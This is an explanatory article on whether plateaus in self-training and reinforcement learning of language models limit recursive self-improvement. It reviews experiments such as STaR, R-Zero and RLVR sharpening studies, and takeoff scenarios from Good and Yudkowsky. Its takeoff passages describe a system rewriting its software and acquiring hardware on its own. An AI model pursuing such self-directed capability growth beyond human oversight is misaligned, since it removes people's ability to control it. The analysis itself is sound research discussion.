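# Whether self-training plateaus limit recursive self-improvement

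## Self-training, plateaus and the argument that links them to takeoff

Self-training means training an AI model on its own outputs to improve it. The model generates answers, a procedure selects the better ones, developers train the model on those, and the cycle repeats. Measured performance usually rises for a few rounds and then plateaus, meaning that it levels off even though training continues. Some researchers think plateaus indicate a limit on what a system can learn from its own outputs, and therefore doubt that AI systems improving other AI systems could cause a sudden leap beyond human ability. Others attribute plateaus to flaws in current methods. Still others think AI could speed up AI research whether or not self-training plateaus.

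### How a self-training loop works

Most of the systems at issue are language models. A language model is a neural network that, given some text, assigns a probability to each possible next word or fragment of a word. It writes by drawing from those probabilities, one piece at a time. Developers first train the network on a very large amount of text, most of it written by people. The base model is the model before any self-training or reinforcement learning.

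Suppose developers want a base model to get better at arithmetic. They give it the problem 17 × 24 and collect eight worked solutions, which differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. Three end in the right answer, 408. Four end in 398, because the model took 17 × 4 to be 58 instead of 68, and one ends in 418. The developers check the answers with a calculator, discard the five wrong solutions, and adjust the network to make the three right ones more probable. After they do the same with thousands of other problems, the model might reach 408 in five or six attempts out of eight, and the next round starts with this updated model.

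Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, trace this recipe to a method called STaR and call it the backbone of self-training for reasoning. They also note that checking only the final answer lets lucky guesses through. For example, a solution to 17 × 24 with two mistakes that cancel (17 × 20 = 330 and 17 × 4 = 78) still ends in the correct answer, 408, and the model learns from it.

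The example shows one reason why such a loop slows down. Once the model solves a problem eight times out of eight, it learns little more from its solutions. If it never solves a problem, the calculator has no correct solutions to keep. If the model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, a round of eight attempts yields a usable solution only about 8% of the time (1 − 0.99⁸). The gains come mostly from the problems in between, and the number of those problems shrinks unless somebody supplies new ones.

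The calculator here is the evaluator, the part of the loop that decides which outputs count as good. Other loops use a proof checker, software tests, a human rater or a second language model instead. Without the calculator, a loop that kept the model's most frequent answer would keep the four solutions ending in 398. Training would then make the model more likely to repeat its mistake with 17 × 4, while the score for agreement among its attempts rose. In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) warn more generally that if one model family supplies the proposal, the target and the judgement, a better score may reflect growing agreement with itself and no growth in competence.

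A loop like this, whose examples, targets and judgements all come from the model, is a closed loop. The calculator is an outside signal, a source of correction that the model did not produce. Other writers use "closed" more loosely. Chen and colleagues apply it to any loop that runs without human review, and *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes a "closed-loop lifecycle" that may still include separate teacher models and verifiers. Claims about strictly closed loops may not hold for loops that are closed only in these looser senses.

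The arithmetic recipe trains only on successes. Reinforcement learning also uses failures, by scoring every attempt and making high-scoring attempts more probable and low-scoring ones less so. When an automatic check supplies the score, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, identifies RLVR as the technique behind today's reasoning models.

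In self-play, the model also generates its own tasks or opponents. A chess program that trains against itself produces nearly all of its own games, but Zenil and colleagues do not count this as a closed loop because the rules of chess and the definition of a win come from outside. Strictly closed loops seem to be the minority in practice. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reviews 45 self-improving systems, 69% of which improve against a target that a machine can check, such as a test suite, an answer key or a numerical objective. Their gains are real, but these checks can certify them only on tasks with such a target.

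### Recursive self-improvement and takeoff speed

The idea of AI improving AI is much older than language models. The statistician I. J. Good gave it its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine "could design even better machines", and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, questions the word "unquestionably". For him, whether a system that uses its gains to make further gains keeps getting a good return is an open quantitative issue.

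Recursive self-improvement is the current name for Good's process, in which AI improves AI and each gain helps produce the next. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the term very broadly, to cover an AI that edits its own files, an AI that builds an entirely new system, cases where people still do nearly all the work, and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. Its examples of what has already happened include AI systems finding better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks and a more efficient way to multiply matrices.

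None of those examples involves a model learning from its own text. An AI can help improve its successor by writing the training software, proposing a different network design or running experiments, and the successor may then learn from whatever data its developers choose. Training a model on its own outputs is one of several possible routes to recursive self-improvement. Good's argument does not depend on that route, because it is about designing machines, and he declined to predict how the later designs would work: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

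Self-training is easy to confuse with recursive self-improvement because a model that writes its own training material appears to be improving itself already. Zenil and colleagues object that Good imagined a machine that gets better at making better machines, so that a gain in ability also improves the process behind the next gain, rather than one that produces more artefacts of the same kind. A self-training loop can raise a model's arithmetic score for ten rounds without getting any better at training models.

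Takeoff speed is how fast AI would go from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. In the slow scenario of the *Superintelligence FAQ*, people have about fifty years after AI reaches average human intelligence to work with the machines as equals and build institutions around them. A moderate takeoff goes from below human level to above it relatively quickly. The fastest is Yudkowsky's "hard takeoff", in which a system reinvests its gains on short timescales, first by rewriting its own software or acquiring more hardware, without waiting for new chip factories. He also describes two milder outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", each round of reinvestment returns less than the last and progress gradually stops. In an "intelligence combustion", AI speeds up growth gradually and steadily.

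### The four premises

The argument from plateaus to a slow takeoff needs four premises:

1. Loops in which a model learns from its own outputs level off.
2. They level off because of what such learning is, and better methods would not change that.
3. Rapid recursive self-improvement would have to run on such loops.
4. Nothing from outside the loops would relieve them fast enough.

If all four premises hold, improvement levels off and takeoff is not fast. Popular versions of the argument tend to skip the later steps. *Why Model Collapse In LLMs Is Inevitable With Self-Learning* (2026), an article on the technology news site Hackaday, goes straight from Zenil's work to the conclusion that self-training will probably lead to collapse and no superintelligence. Collapse is a stronger claim than a plateau, since it means that performance or variety falls as the loop continues. The article also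 assumes premise (3), that self-training is the only way for AI to improve AI, without arguing for it.

Each premise is disputed. Several studies report gains that continue over repeated rounds, which counts against premise (1), though *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) credits such gains to human-designed pipelines that bring in intelligence from outside. Researchers who are trying to repair stalled loops reject premise (2). Forethought's essay on data rejects premise (3), arguing that better AI software does not have to come from more data. Proof checkers, running programs and laboratory instruments could correct a loop, which counts against premise (4). Zenil and colleagues, whose work sceptics often cite, list such sources of correction themselves.

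**The limit reading** accepts premises (1) and (2). On this view, a plateau is expected because a model trained only to imitate its predecessor's text does best when it reproduces that predecessor exactly, as Zenil and colleagues show, so nothing in the procedure favours a better model. An experiment by Nakamura and colleagues fits this view. They trained open models on their own text for three rounds, found no improvement on a set of standard tests, and concluded that the failure is inherent in naive self-training. The word "naive" matters because the only selection they tried was a filter on how predictable each text was to the model that wrote it, and the models got no information about which texts were true or useful.

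A second line of support concerns the evaluator. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) treats agents as programs that submit proposed updates to a check. It proves that if proposals may refer to the check itself, no check that always finishes can accept every genuine improvement and reject every false one. The theorem applies to outside evaluators as much as to internal ones, so it is not specific to learning from oneself. It also allows for a cautious check that rejects some good updates. If the evaluation and the number of proposals have fixed limits, the guarantees hold again, relative to a bounded score. The theorem therefore rules out a perfect judge for unlimited self-improvement, but premise (2) claims more than that.

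On **the method reading**, present loops stall because of how they are built. In the arithmetic example, the loop ran short of problems at the right difficulty and let bad reasoning through, and both faults look repairable. Supporters can also point to work by Lin, described by Chen and colleagues, in which a model's coding performance climbed and then collapsed even though an automatic test accurately scored every attempt. This suggests that the problem was in the training dynamics rather than a shortage of outside signal. The survey also finds that, at least five times in 2026, researchers in otherwise unconnected areas arrived at the same repair, which is to let the evaluator improve along with the model. Chen and colleagues do not say that the repair works, and an evaluator that learns from the model it judges may only move the circularity to the evaluator. Yang and colleagues are more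 hopeful, and envisage models that need people only to start them off and may then improve past human level.

Much of the dispute depends on what "such loops" means. If the phrase covers only closed loops, premise (2) is at its most plausible, since nothing in the loop distinguishes a better answer from a more familiar one. But premise (3) is then hard to believe, because an AI that does AI research can run its code, measure a new model on fresh problems and see an experiment fail. If the phrase covers every loop that trains on self-generated material, premise (3) becomes somewhat more plausible, but premise (2) is hard to reconcile with how far chess programs improved through self-play. The argument works only if both premises are true under the same meaning. Zenil and colleagues call their thesis "narrower than a universal impossibility theorem". They hold that a credible self-improving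 system must propose changes and test them against something other than its own output distribution, and they think some current systems already move in that direction.

A third position rejects premise (3) without disputing premises (1) and (2). On this view, progress would still be rapid even if self-training always stalled, because AI researchers would discover better learning algorithms instead of training on more self-generated text. The main argument, from Forethought's essay, is that software progress means getting the same capabilities from less computing power and less data, so an explosion need not be driven by a growing supply of data. The essay does not concede premise (2), since it expects AI to produce training data of better than human quality. It does concede that this will be harder than drawing on human expertise, and that data could delay the point at which AI first matches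 human researchers. Its case rests on reasoning about how research would go after that point, which no experiment has yet tested.

The four premises are also compatible with a plateau at any height. A loop that levels off just above its starting point would hold takeoff back, but one that levels off far above human ability might allow a very fast rise first. Forethought's paper on explosion dynamics makes the same point about growth in general, which can be explosive through many orders of magnitude and still flatten in the end. Fast takeoff also doesn't follow if the argument fails. Yudkowsky's fizzle happens because good ideas get harder to find, whatever data the machines learn from, so takeoff could stay slow even if researchers fixed every stalled loop.

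## What repeated rounds of self-training have produced

Premise (1), that self-training loops level off, is the easiest of the four to test. Researchers run a loop for several rounds and record a score after each one. Interpreting the scores is harder, because they can flatten for four different reasons, and only one of them is a plateau.

### Four causes of a flat line

Suppose a model scores 60% on a maths test before self-training, then 68%, 71% and 71.5% after the first three rounds. If this is a plateau, the score will stay near 72% in further rounds. If it is the start of a collapse, the score will fall. The two can look alike at this stage because a curve is nearly flat around its peak. The model's outputs can also become less varied while the score holds steady, which a chart of scores won't show.

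The test may instead have too few valid hard questions left to measure further progress. If most of the remaining 28.5% are ambiguous or have a wrong answer in the key, the model could keep improving while its score barely rises. Or the researchers may have stopped the run early. After an initial jump of eight points, the model was gaining half a point per round, and another twenty rounds would add ten points if the gains did not shrink further.

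To tell these cases apart, researchers can train for longer, test the model on harder problems and measure how varied its outputs are. They also need to repeat the run, since scores vary by chance between runs. Each check takes computing time, and most experiments include only some of them.

### Training on unselected text

Nakamura and colleagues tested the simplest kind of loop, in which a model writes text and trains on it without any check that the text is true. They used two OLMo-2 models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). OLMo-2's original training text is public, so the researchers could measure whether the loop made the models worse at predicting it.

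In each of three rounds, the current model generated one billion tokens (words or fragments of words) and then trained on them. In some runs it wrote each text from scratch, and in others it continued the first 3 or 64 tokens of a passage from the original training text. The researchers tracked the average score on six standard tests, which cover areas such as general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. They also tracked perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token of a text. A perplexity of 11 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 11 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

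| Model | Tokens given at the start | Average before the loop | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Perplexity, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | none | 59.9 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 58.6 | 11.04, 11.84 |
| 7B | 3 | 59.9 | 59.2 | 58.7 | 58.4 | 11.04, 11.99 |
| 7B | 64 | 59.9 | 59.8 | 59.5 | 59.0 | 11.04, 12.01 |
| 13B | none | 65.3 | 64.5 | 64.2 | 63.6 | 9.61, 10.24 |
| 13B | 3 | 65.3 | 64.6 | 64.0 | 63.1 | 9.61, 10.07 |
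| 13B | 64 | 65.3 | 64.0 | 63.9 | 63.6 | 9.61, 10.12 |

The average score fell in every round of every run, a mild collapse that was still under way when the runs ended. After three rounds the models had lost between 0.9 and 2.2 points. These losses are probably not chance, because what appears to be the same 7B run scores 59.5 in one of the paper's tables and 59.7 in another, which suggests the noise is closer to 0.2 points.

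A badly chosen training setting, such as too high a learning rate, could also have caused the decline. To check, Nakamura and colleagues repeated one round with a billion tokens from the two collections that OLMo-2's developers had used for pre-training. The 7B model's average rose to 60.6 with one collection and 66.3 with the other. About half of the larger jump came from a single reading test, where the score rose from 40.7 to 59.8, and the researchers do not explain why. The 13B model gained nothing on average from either collection (65.3 and 65.1, against 65.3 before), although its perplexity improved. The settings therefore do not seem to be at fault, but the experiment left the 13B model little room for improvement, since even good text did not raise its average. In that round, the 13B model scored 0.6 to 0.8 points lower with self-generated text than with the pre-training collections.

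To look for a cause, the researchers had the 7B model write three times as much text as needed, sorted the texts by perplexity and trained on only one third. The most predictable third gave an average score of 59.8, the middle third 59.9 and the least predictable third 59.5, the same as without the filter. At best, the filter cancelled one round's loss. They also measured how varied the texts were by converting each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists. Variety had no consistent relationship with the test scores, so they doubt that a lack of it was the main problem.

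Text quality looked like a better explanation. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared samples of the generated text with samples of the original training text. When the 7B model wrote from nothing, GPT-4o preferred the generated sample in 10.8% of pairs in the first round and 1.4% by the third. The text therefore deteriorated much faster than the test scores.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that the collapse is "inherent to the training procedure". This is reasonable for the procedure they ran, because they saw no gain with either of two model sizes, any of three ways of starting the text, or a filter. But they ran only three rounds. Nothing in their loop favoured true text over false, so we can learn little from the experiment about loops that keep only correct answers.

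Their other claim is that other teams' successes probably come from human-designed pipelines. They infer this from differences between earlier studies, since none of their own runs used such a pipeline. Even if they are right, it may not matter much for takeoff. Yang and colleagues count a loop as self-improvement if it runs without continuing human correction and each round builds on the last, so a pipeline that people design once and then leave alone would qualify.

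### Training on checked answers

Most self-training loops select which of their outputs to train on. Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR, the method in the arithmetic example, in 2022, and Singh and colleagues published a similar method, ReST-EM, in 2023. In *Progress or Regress?* (2024), Wu, Li and Liu followed loops of this kind over repeated rounds and measured more than accuracy.

The researchers started with three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and four sets of problems: common-sense questions, school word problems (GSM8K), competition maths (MATH) and short programs (MBPP). They first trained each model on the solutions that came with the problems. In every later round, the model wrote 50 answers to each training problem, and the researchers checked them against the answer key. One version of the loop trained on the correct answers. Another used direct preference optimisation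 (DPO), which takes a correct and an incorrect answer to the same problem and makes the correct one more probable relative to the other. A third alternated between the two methods.

Accuracy on a single attempt (pass@1) rose in all three versions of the training loop, then levelled off or dipped slightly after four or five rounds. The largest gains were on school word problems, where one model rose from 41.6% to 53.9%. On short programs, Mistral-7B's best result was 37.0%, up from 35.2%. No model scored above 19% on competition maths, so the tests still had room to show improvement, and this looks like a true plateau for these methods. Reusing the same training problems in every round probably contributed, and the programming set had only 374 of them.

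Wu and colleagues then tested whether the models had learned to solve anything new. For Mistral-7B, they took the test problems that a later version solved but the first version had failed, and gave the first version up to 64 attempts at each. It solved nearly all of them. They concluded that the loop had mostly taught the model to choose correct answers it could already produce. Researchers have since argued about whether reinforcement learning in general does anything more than this sharpening. The evidence is weakest for the common-sense test, because each question has five options and 64 guesses will almost always include the right one.

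The variety of answers also fell with each round, in wording, in meaning and, for maths, in the number of different equations the model used. This was true of both correct and incorrect answers. To test transfer, Wu and colleagues trained on school word problems and tested on algebra problems at five levels of difficulty. The two versions that trained directly on correct answers got worse at algebra as the rounds went on. The DPO version got better overall, but the gap between easy and hard problems widened, so its higher total score doesn't necessarily mean it got better at hard algebra.

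Single-attempt accuracy plateaued in these loops, but variety, and in most versions transfer, began collapsing before accuracy stopped rising. Wu and colleagues describe the process as running "without reliance on external signals", but the answer keys came from outside the model, so the loop was not closed. An outside signal on a limited set of problems evidently does not prevent a plateau.

### A loop that writes its own questions

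When problems run out, a natural response is to have the model write new ones. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does this with two copies of the same base model, a Challenger that writes maths questions and a Solver that answers them. There is no answer key, so the Solver answers each question ten times and the most frequent answer counts as correct.

The Challenger earns the most when the Solver is least sure. If p is the share of the Solver's answers that match the most frequent one, the reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the batch. Before the penalty, a question earns 1 if half the answers agree and 0.2 if nine in ten do. The system then keeps only the questions on which three to seven of the ten answers agree, and trains the Solver to give the most frequent answer. This rule cannot distinguish a hard question from one that the Solver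 gets wrong in a consistent way. In the arithmetic example, where the most frequent answer is 398, the question would earn the Challenger the full reward.

Even so, scores rose. The table shows averages over seven maths tests, and its third column gives the scores from a comparison run in which the Challenger received no training.

| Base model | Before the loop | Untrained Challenger | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
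|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.58 | 44.36 | 48.06 | 48.44 | 49.07 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.18 | 51.87 | 53.39 | 53.84 | 54.69 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.64 | 27.51 | 27.76 | 28.20 | 29.32 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.41 | 36.98 | 37.80 | 38.23 | 38.52 |

For three of the four models, most of the improvement came in the first round. The two Qwen3 models then gained less than a point per round. All four were still improving after round 3. The 4B model also gained 7.5 points on tests of general reasoning, although it had trained only on maths. These numbers alone would make premise (1) look doubtful.

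The scores that level off in the table fell when training continued. In a longer run with the 4B model, the average peaked at 49.1 after round 3 and dropped to 46.5 after a fourth round, which is below its level after round 1 but still above the starting point. When a single model played both roles, its score peaked after round 1 and fell in every later round. Huang and colleagues found that larger models also declined, but later.

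The majority answers also became less reliable as the questions got harder. The researchers estimate that 71% were correct in round 1 and 42% in round 4. But models don't seem to start getting worse at any particular error rate. A model with 0.6 billion parameters began to get worse when 71% of its training answers were correct, while the 4B model kept improving until the share fell to 49%. Huang and colleagues suspect that the loop also loses variety or amplifies the model's own biases.

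Scores on individual tests show other ways to misread a chart. On school word problems, the 4B model scored 91.3%, 91.7% and 92.1% in the three rounds, so it had very little room to improve. On the 2025 edition of AIME, a hard competition, its score fell from 9.2% to 4.3% after round 2 and stayed there, while its score on the easier AMC rose from 52.5% to 57.3% in round 3. The average gain of 0.6 points in round 3 was the net result of several larger gains and losses.

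### A loop that runs programs to check its data

*Recursive Self-Improvement in Unified Multimodal Models* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, October 2026) reports a training loop in which the model's score rose in each of four rounds. The model handles both text and images, and its task is to draw charts from written requests. In each round it draws a set of charts, inspects them for mistakes, and writes programs that draw correct charts of the kinds it got wrong. Running a program produces an image and an exact record of what the image contains, and the system keeps the chart only if that record matches the specification. Wang and colleagues call this a closed loop, but running the programs provides an outside signal.

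The share of requirements that the charts met rose over successive rounds from 45.5% to 52.8%, 56.1%, 57.4% and 59.0%, gains of 7.3, 3.3, 1.3 and 1.6 points. Repeating one round's training with different random choices moved the score by at most 0.4 points. Every gain is larger than this noise, but the 0.3-point difference between the last two gains is not. Gains slowed much less on the harder half of the test, which has unfamiliar topics and number formats, where they were 4.2, 2.7, 2.0 and 2.2 points.

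Part of the slowdown may come from how the researchers chose the training data. In round 3 they replaced the whole vocabulary of the charts, and the model's accuracy at writing category labels with the old words fell from 72% to 60%. From round 4 on, half of the charts kept earlier words, and the model recovered them. The loop had not plateaued after four rounds, but it was too short to show whether a plateau was near.

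In the comparison runs, more training on the original data left the score at 46.3%. When the model drew two images for each request and trained on the one it rated higher, it gained only 0.5 points on the easier half of the test and 1.2 on the harder half, while training on program-checked charts for the same requests gained 8.6 and 4.2 points. The weak result from the model's own ratings is consistent with what Nakamura and colleagues saw with their perplexity filter, where the model also selected its training data by its own measure.

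Wang and colleagues used the starting version of their own model to score the charts, but scores from another model that shared no weights or training data with it showed the same trend. The loop made the model better at the kind of chart it practised but did little for harder charts. Its score on a much harder, independent chart test rose from 11.0% to 11.9%, while the run that continued with the original data reached 11.7%. The model also lost 2.6 and 3.0 points on two tests of general image understanding.

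### How researchers estimate an asymptote

In these experiments, gains usually shrink after the first rounds. To learn whether they are shrinking towards a ceiling, researchers can fit a curve to the scores they have and extend it. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, did this for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour of work by one graphics processor. Their curve is

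R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

Here C is the amount of computing spent on training, and R(C) is the share of attempts that are correct after that much training. R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the asymptote, which the curve approaches but does not pass. Cmid is the amount of computing at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose a model starts at 50% with an asymptote of 80%, B is 1, and Cmid is one million attempts, using the number of attempts as a proxy for compute. After one million attempts, Cmid / C is 1, so the model has made half of the possible 30-point gain and scores 65%. After four million, the fraction is 1 / (1 + ¼), or 0.8, and the score is 74%. After nine million, it is 77%. Gaining nearly all of the remaining three points would take about a hundred million attempts.

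The same example shows how little the early part of a run reveals about the ceiling. A curve with an asymptote of 90%, B of about 0.66 and Cmid of about 2.2 million attempts also gives 65% at one million and 74% at four million. At nine million it gives 79%, compared with 77% for the curve with an asymptote of 80%. Random variation in the scores could easily hide that difference.

Khatri and colleagues set aside 1,000 maths problems from their training collection. Every 100 training steps, they had the model attempt each problem 16 times. They ignored the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when scores are often erratic, and fitted a curve to the rest. The asymptotes from three repeated runs agreed to within about two percentage points. In their largest test, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the scores up to 100,000.

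The predicted plateau depends heavily on the choice of formula. For that long run, their formula gave an asymptote of 64.5%, close to the roughly 65% at which the scores settled. A power law, which researchers normally use for pre-training, gave 100% when fitted to the same early data and 74% when the first 5,000 GPU-hours were left out. It gave the right answer only when fitted to the late part of the run, after the scores had clearly flattened.

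Even when the formula fits well, it describes only one method on one set of problems. Khatri and colleagues state that it assumes a fixed model and fixed training data, and in their runs they used additional compute to repeat the same problems. Changing the method moved the asymptote. In one early version, the software that generated the attempts and the software that trained on them calculated slightly different probabilities for the same token. Computing the model's last layer in higher precision raised the asymptote from 52% to 61%. Someone who had seen only the earlier run could have mistaken 52% for the limit of what the model could learn from its own attempts. Letting the model write longer answers and training on more problems at a time also raised the asymptote, although both slowed progress at first. A much larger model overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning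 compute.

After Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices into one recipe, undoing them one at a time mostly changed how fast the model approached the ceiling and barely moved the ceiling. This is some evidence that a given model and set of problems have a ceiling that a well-tuned method cannot easily shift. The estimated ceiling applies only to problems like those in training. In some runs with small batches, scores on outside tests stopped rising while the score on held-out problems of the training type was still going up.

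It is also unclear how often training goes far enough to show a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that scores usually flatten only late, well beyond the amount of computing most runs use. The paper compares the formula above with a simpler one without a ceiling, in which every doubling of computing adds the same number of points. Both fitted the measured scores almost perfectly, and in maths both gave reliable predictions up to about twice the computing already used. The simpler formula must fail eventually, because no model can solve more than 100% of the problems. Until a run goes far enough for the two curves to separate, its scores are consistent with either a nearby plateau or slow growth that continues for a long time.

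## Whether reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model

Khatri and colleagues' fitted curves suggest that a given model has a ceiling on a given set of problems, but they don't explain why. One proposed explanation is that RLVR only sharpens the base model, making correct answers it could already produce more likely without adding new ones. The base model would then set the ceiling. This is the most testable form of the limit reading. If true, it would also be a strong result, because RLVR gets an outside signal on every attempt, and a loop without one would presumably do no better.

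### Why the number of attempts matters

To test for sharpening, researchers compare the base model with the trained model and give each of them many attempts per problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving the problem at least once in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

because (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k attempts fail. The average over a whole test is the share of problems the model would solve with k attempts at each.

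Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves problem A on 30% of attempts and problem B on 5%. After RLVR, the model solves A on 90% of attempts and B on only 0.1%.

| Attempts per problem | Base model, average | Trained model, average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5% | 45% |
| 4 | 47% | 50% |
| 16 | 78% | 51% |
| 64 | 98% | 53% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% |

With one attempt, the trained model looks more than twice as good as the base model, but from five attempts on, the base model is ahead. At 64 attempts, the base model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model has only a 6% chance of solving B. Training has made the model reliable on A but much less likely to solve B. The difference disappears at 10,000 attempts because the trained model still has a small chance of solving B on each attempt.

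Researchers treat pass@1 as a measure of reliability and pass@k at large k as a rough measure of how much the model can solve at all. Sharpening should raise only pass@1, while a new ability should raise both.

### What happens with hundreds of attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for maths, programming and problems with diagrams in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For maths, they mostly used open models that other teams had trained with RLVR, starting from Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1-8B. They gave each base model and its trained version up to 1,024 attempts per problem on six tests, from school word problems to the AIME competition.

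As in the example, the trained models led with few attempts, but the base models caught up and passed them after tens or hundreds. On the Minerva maths test, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Two models that do especially well on AIME started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models and still fell behind. The programming and diagram models followed the same pattern.

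The researchers also compared which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems and its trained version solved 19, all among the 23. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had missed. For two AIME problems, the researchers checked how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions, and found that these solutions resembled the ones the base model was most likely to write.

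Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school problems the models had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25, so guessing doesn't explain the result on those problems.

They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and measured it along the way.

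| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Single-attempt accuracy on new problems nearly tripled, while pass@256 fell by 5.2 points. The paper concludes from results like these that RLVR doesn't extend what the model can solve and often narrows it. The evidence for narrowing is less consistent. When the researchers compared six RLVR algorithms after a short run, pass@256 on new problems ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, and three of the six matched or slightly beat the base model's 69.1%.

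Other work also suggests that narrowing is common but avoidable. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, found that after RLVR some questions gained a verified solution, but more lost one. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) treats the loss as a fault in current training and counters it by anchoring the model to its base version, more strongly on some problems than on others. According to the paper, this protects solutions the base model already had but doesn't discover new ones.

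The table also weakens the sharpening thesis as an explanation for plateaus. If RLVR had made every solution within the base model's reach perfectly reliable, the model would have scored about 69% on new problems with a single attempt. It scored 28%, more than 40 points lower, so if that run had levelled off near 30%, the base model's reach could not have been the reason.

Yue and colleagues also tested a model of the same size that had learned from worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, and it beat the base model at every value of k. So a network of that size can do more than its base version does. They suggest that the limit may come from how current RLVR explores. The number of possible texts is vast, the base model steers the attempts towards familiar ones, and nearly all unfamiliar texts are wrong and earn no reward. They don't claim that the limit always holds, and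 they leave open whether much more training would eventually take a model past its base version.

### The exploration barrier

Exploration is weak because correct solutions can be very rare. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in a million attempts. If training returns to that problem 200 times, with eight attempts each time, the model makes 1,600 attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,600, or about 0.16%. In nearly every run, the model never produces a correct solution to reinforce.

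Training on a problem doesn't help if every attempt at it fails. GRPO, the algorithm behind most of these results, makes a group of attempts at each problem and gives each attempt an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. If two attempts out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so the model shifts towards the correct ones. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the model therefore learns nothing from the problems it most needs to learn from.

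Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested whether better algorithms get past this barrier. Methods that reward partial progress, encourage varied answers or assign credit more precisely all failed on a graph-search puzzle that their base model never solved. When they added easier versions of the puzzle to the training set without changing the algorithm, the model eventually solved the hard version. People supplied the easier puzzles, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model can generate useful ones for itself.

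Partial credit did work for a different task. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes programming problems that the base model failed on every sampled attempt. Rewarding only programs that passed all the tests did not help. The researchers then rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed, which gave the model something to improve on but soon stopped helping, so they switched back to rewarding only complete success. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test. Then the model found a solution, and by the end of training it solved nearly all of the problems.

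This is hard to call sharpening in any useful sense, since the model went from no observed successes to almost complete success without seeing anybody else's solutions. The improvement depended on an outside signal that was finer than right or wrong. A programmer can provide such a signal with little effort by writing twenty tests for a function, but a maths problem with a single final answer doesn't provide one.

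### How much of the gain is sharpening

If RLVR mostly sharpens the base model, sharpening that model directly should give similar gains. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried this without any training. They raised the probability of each complete solution to a power and sampled in proportion to the result. Suppose a model writes one correct solution with probability 0.4 and two wrong ones with probability 0.3 each. Raising these probabilities to the fourth power gives 0.0256, 0.0081 and 0.0081, so the correct solution comes up about 61% of the time.

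Computing this for every possible text is not feasible, so their algorithm approximates it. It writes part of a solution, picks a random point in it, rewrites everything after that point, and keeps or discards the new version according to how probable the two versions are. With a single attempt at competition maths, programming and science questions, base models using this algorithm nearly matched versions trained with GRPO and sometimes beat them. With several attempts, they did better than the trained models because their answers stayed varied.

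The method works without an answer key, so it makes a mistake more common whenever the mistake is more probable than the correct solution, as does a loop that trains on its most frequent answers. RLVR can correct such a mistake if the right solution turns up at least occasionally. The similar scores show that much of the gain on one attempt requires no new knowledge, but they don't prove that the two methods have the same effect inside the model.

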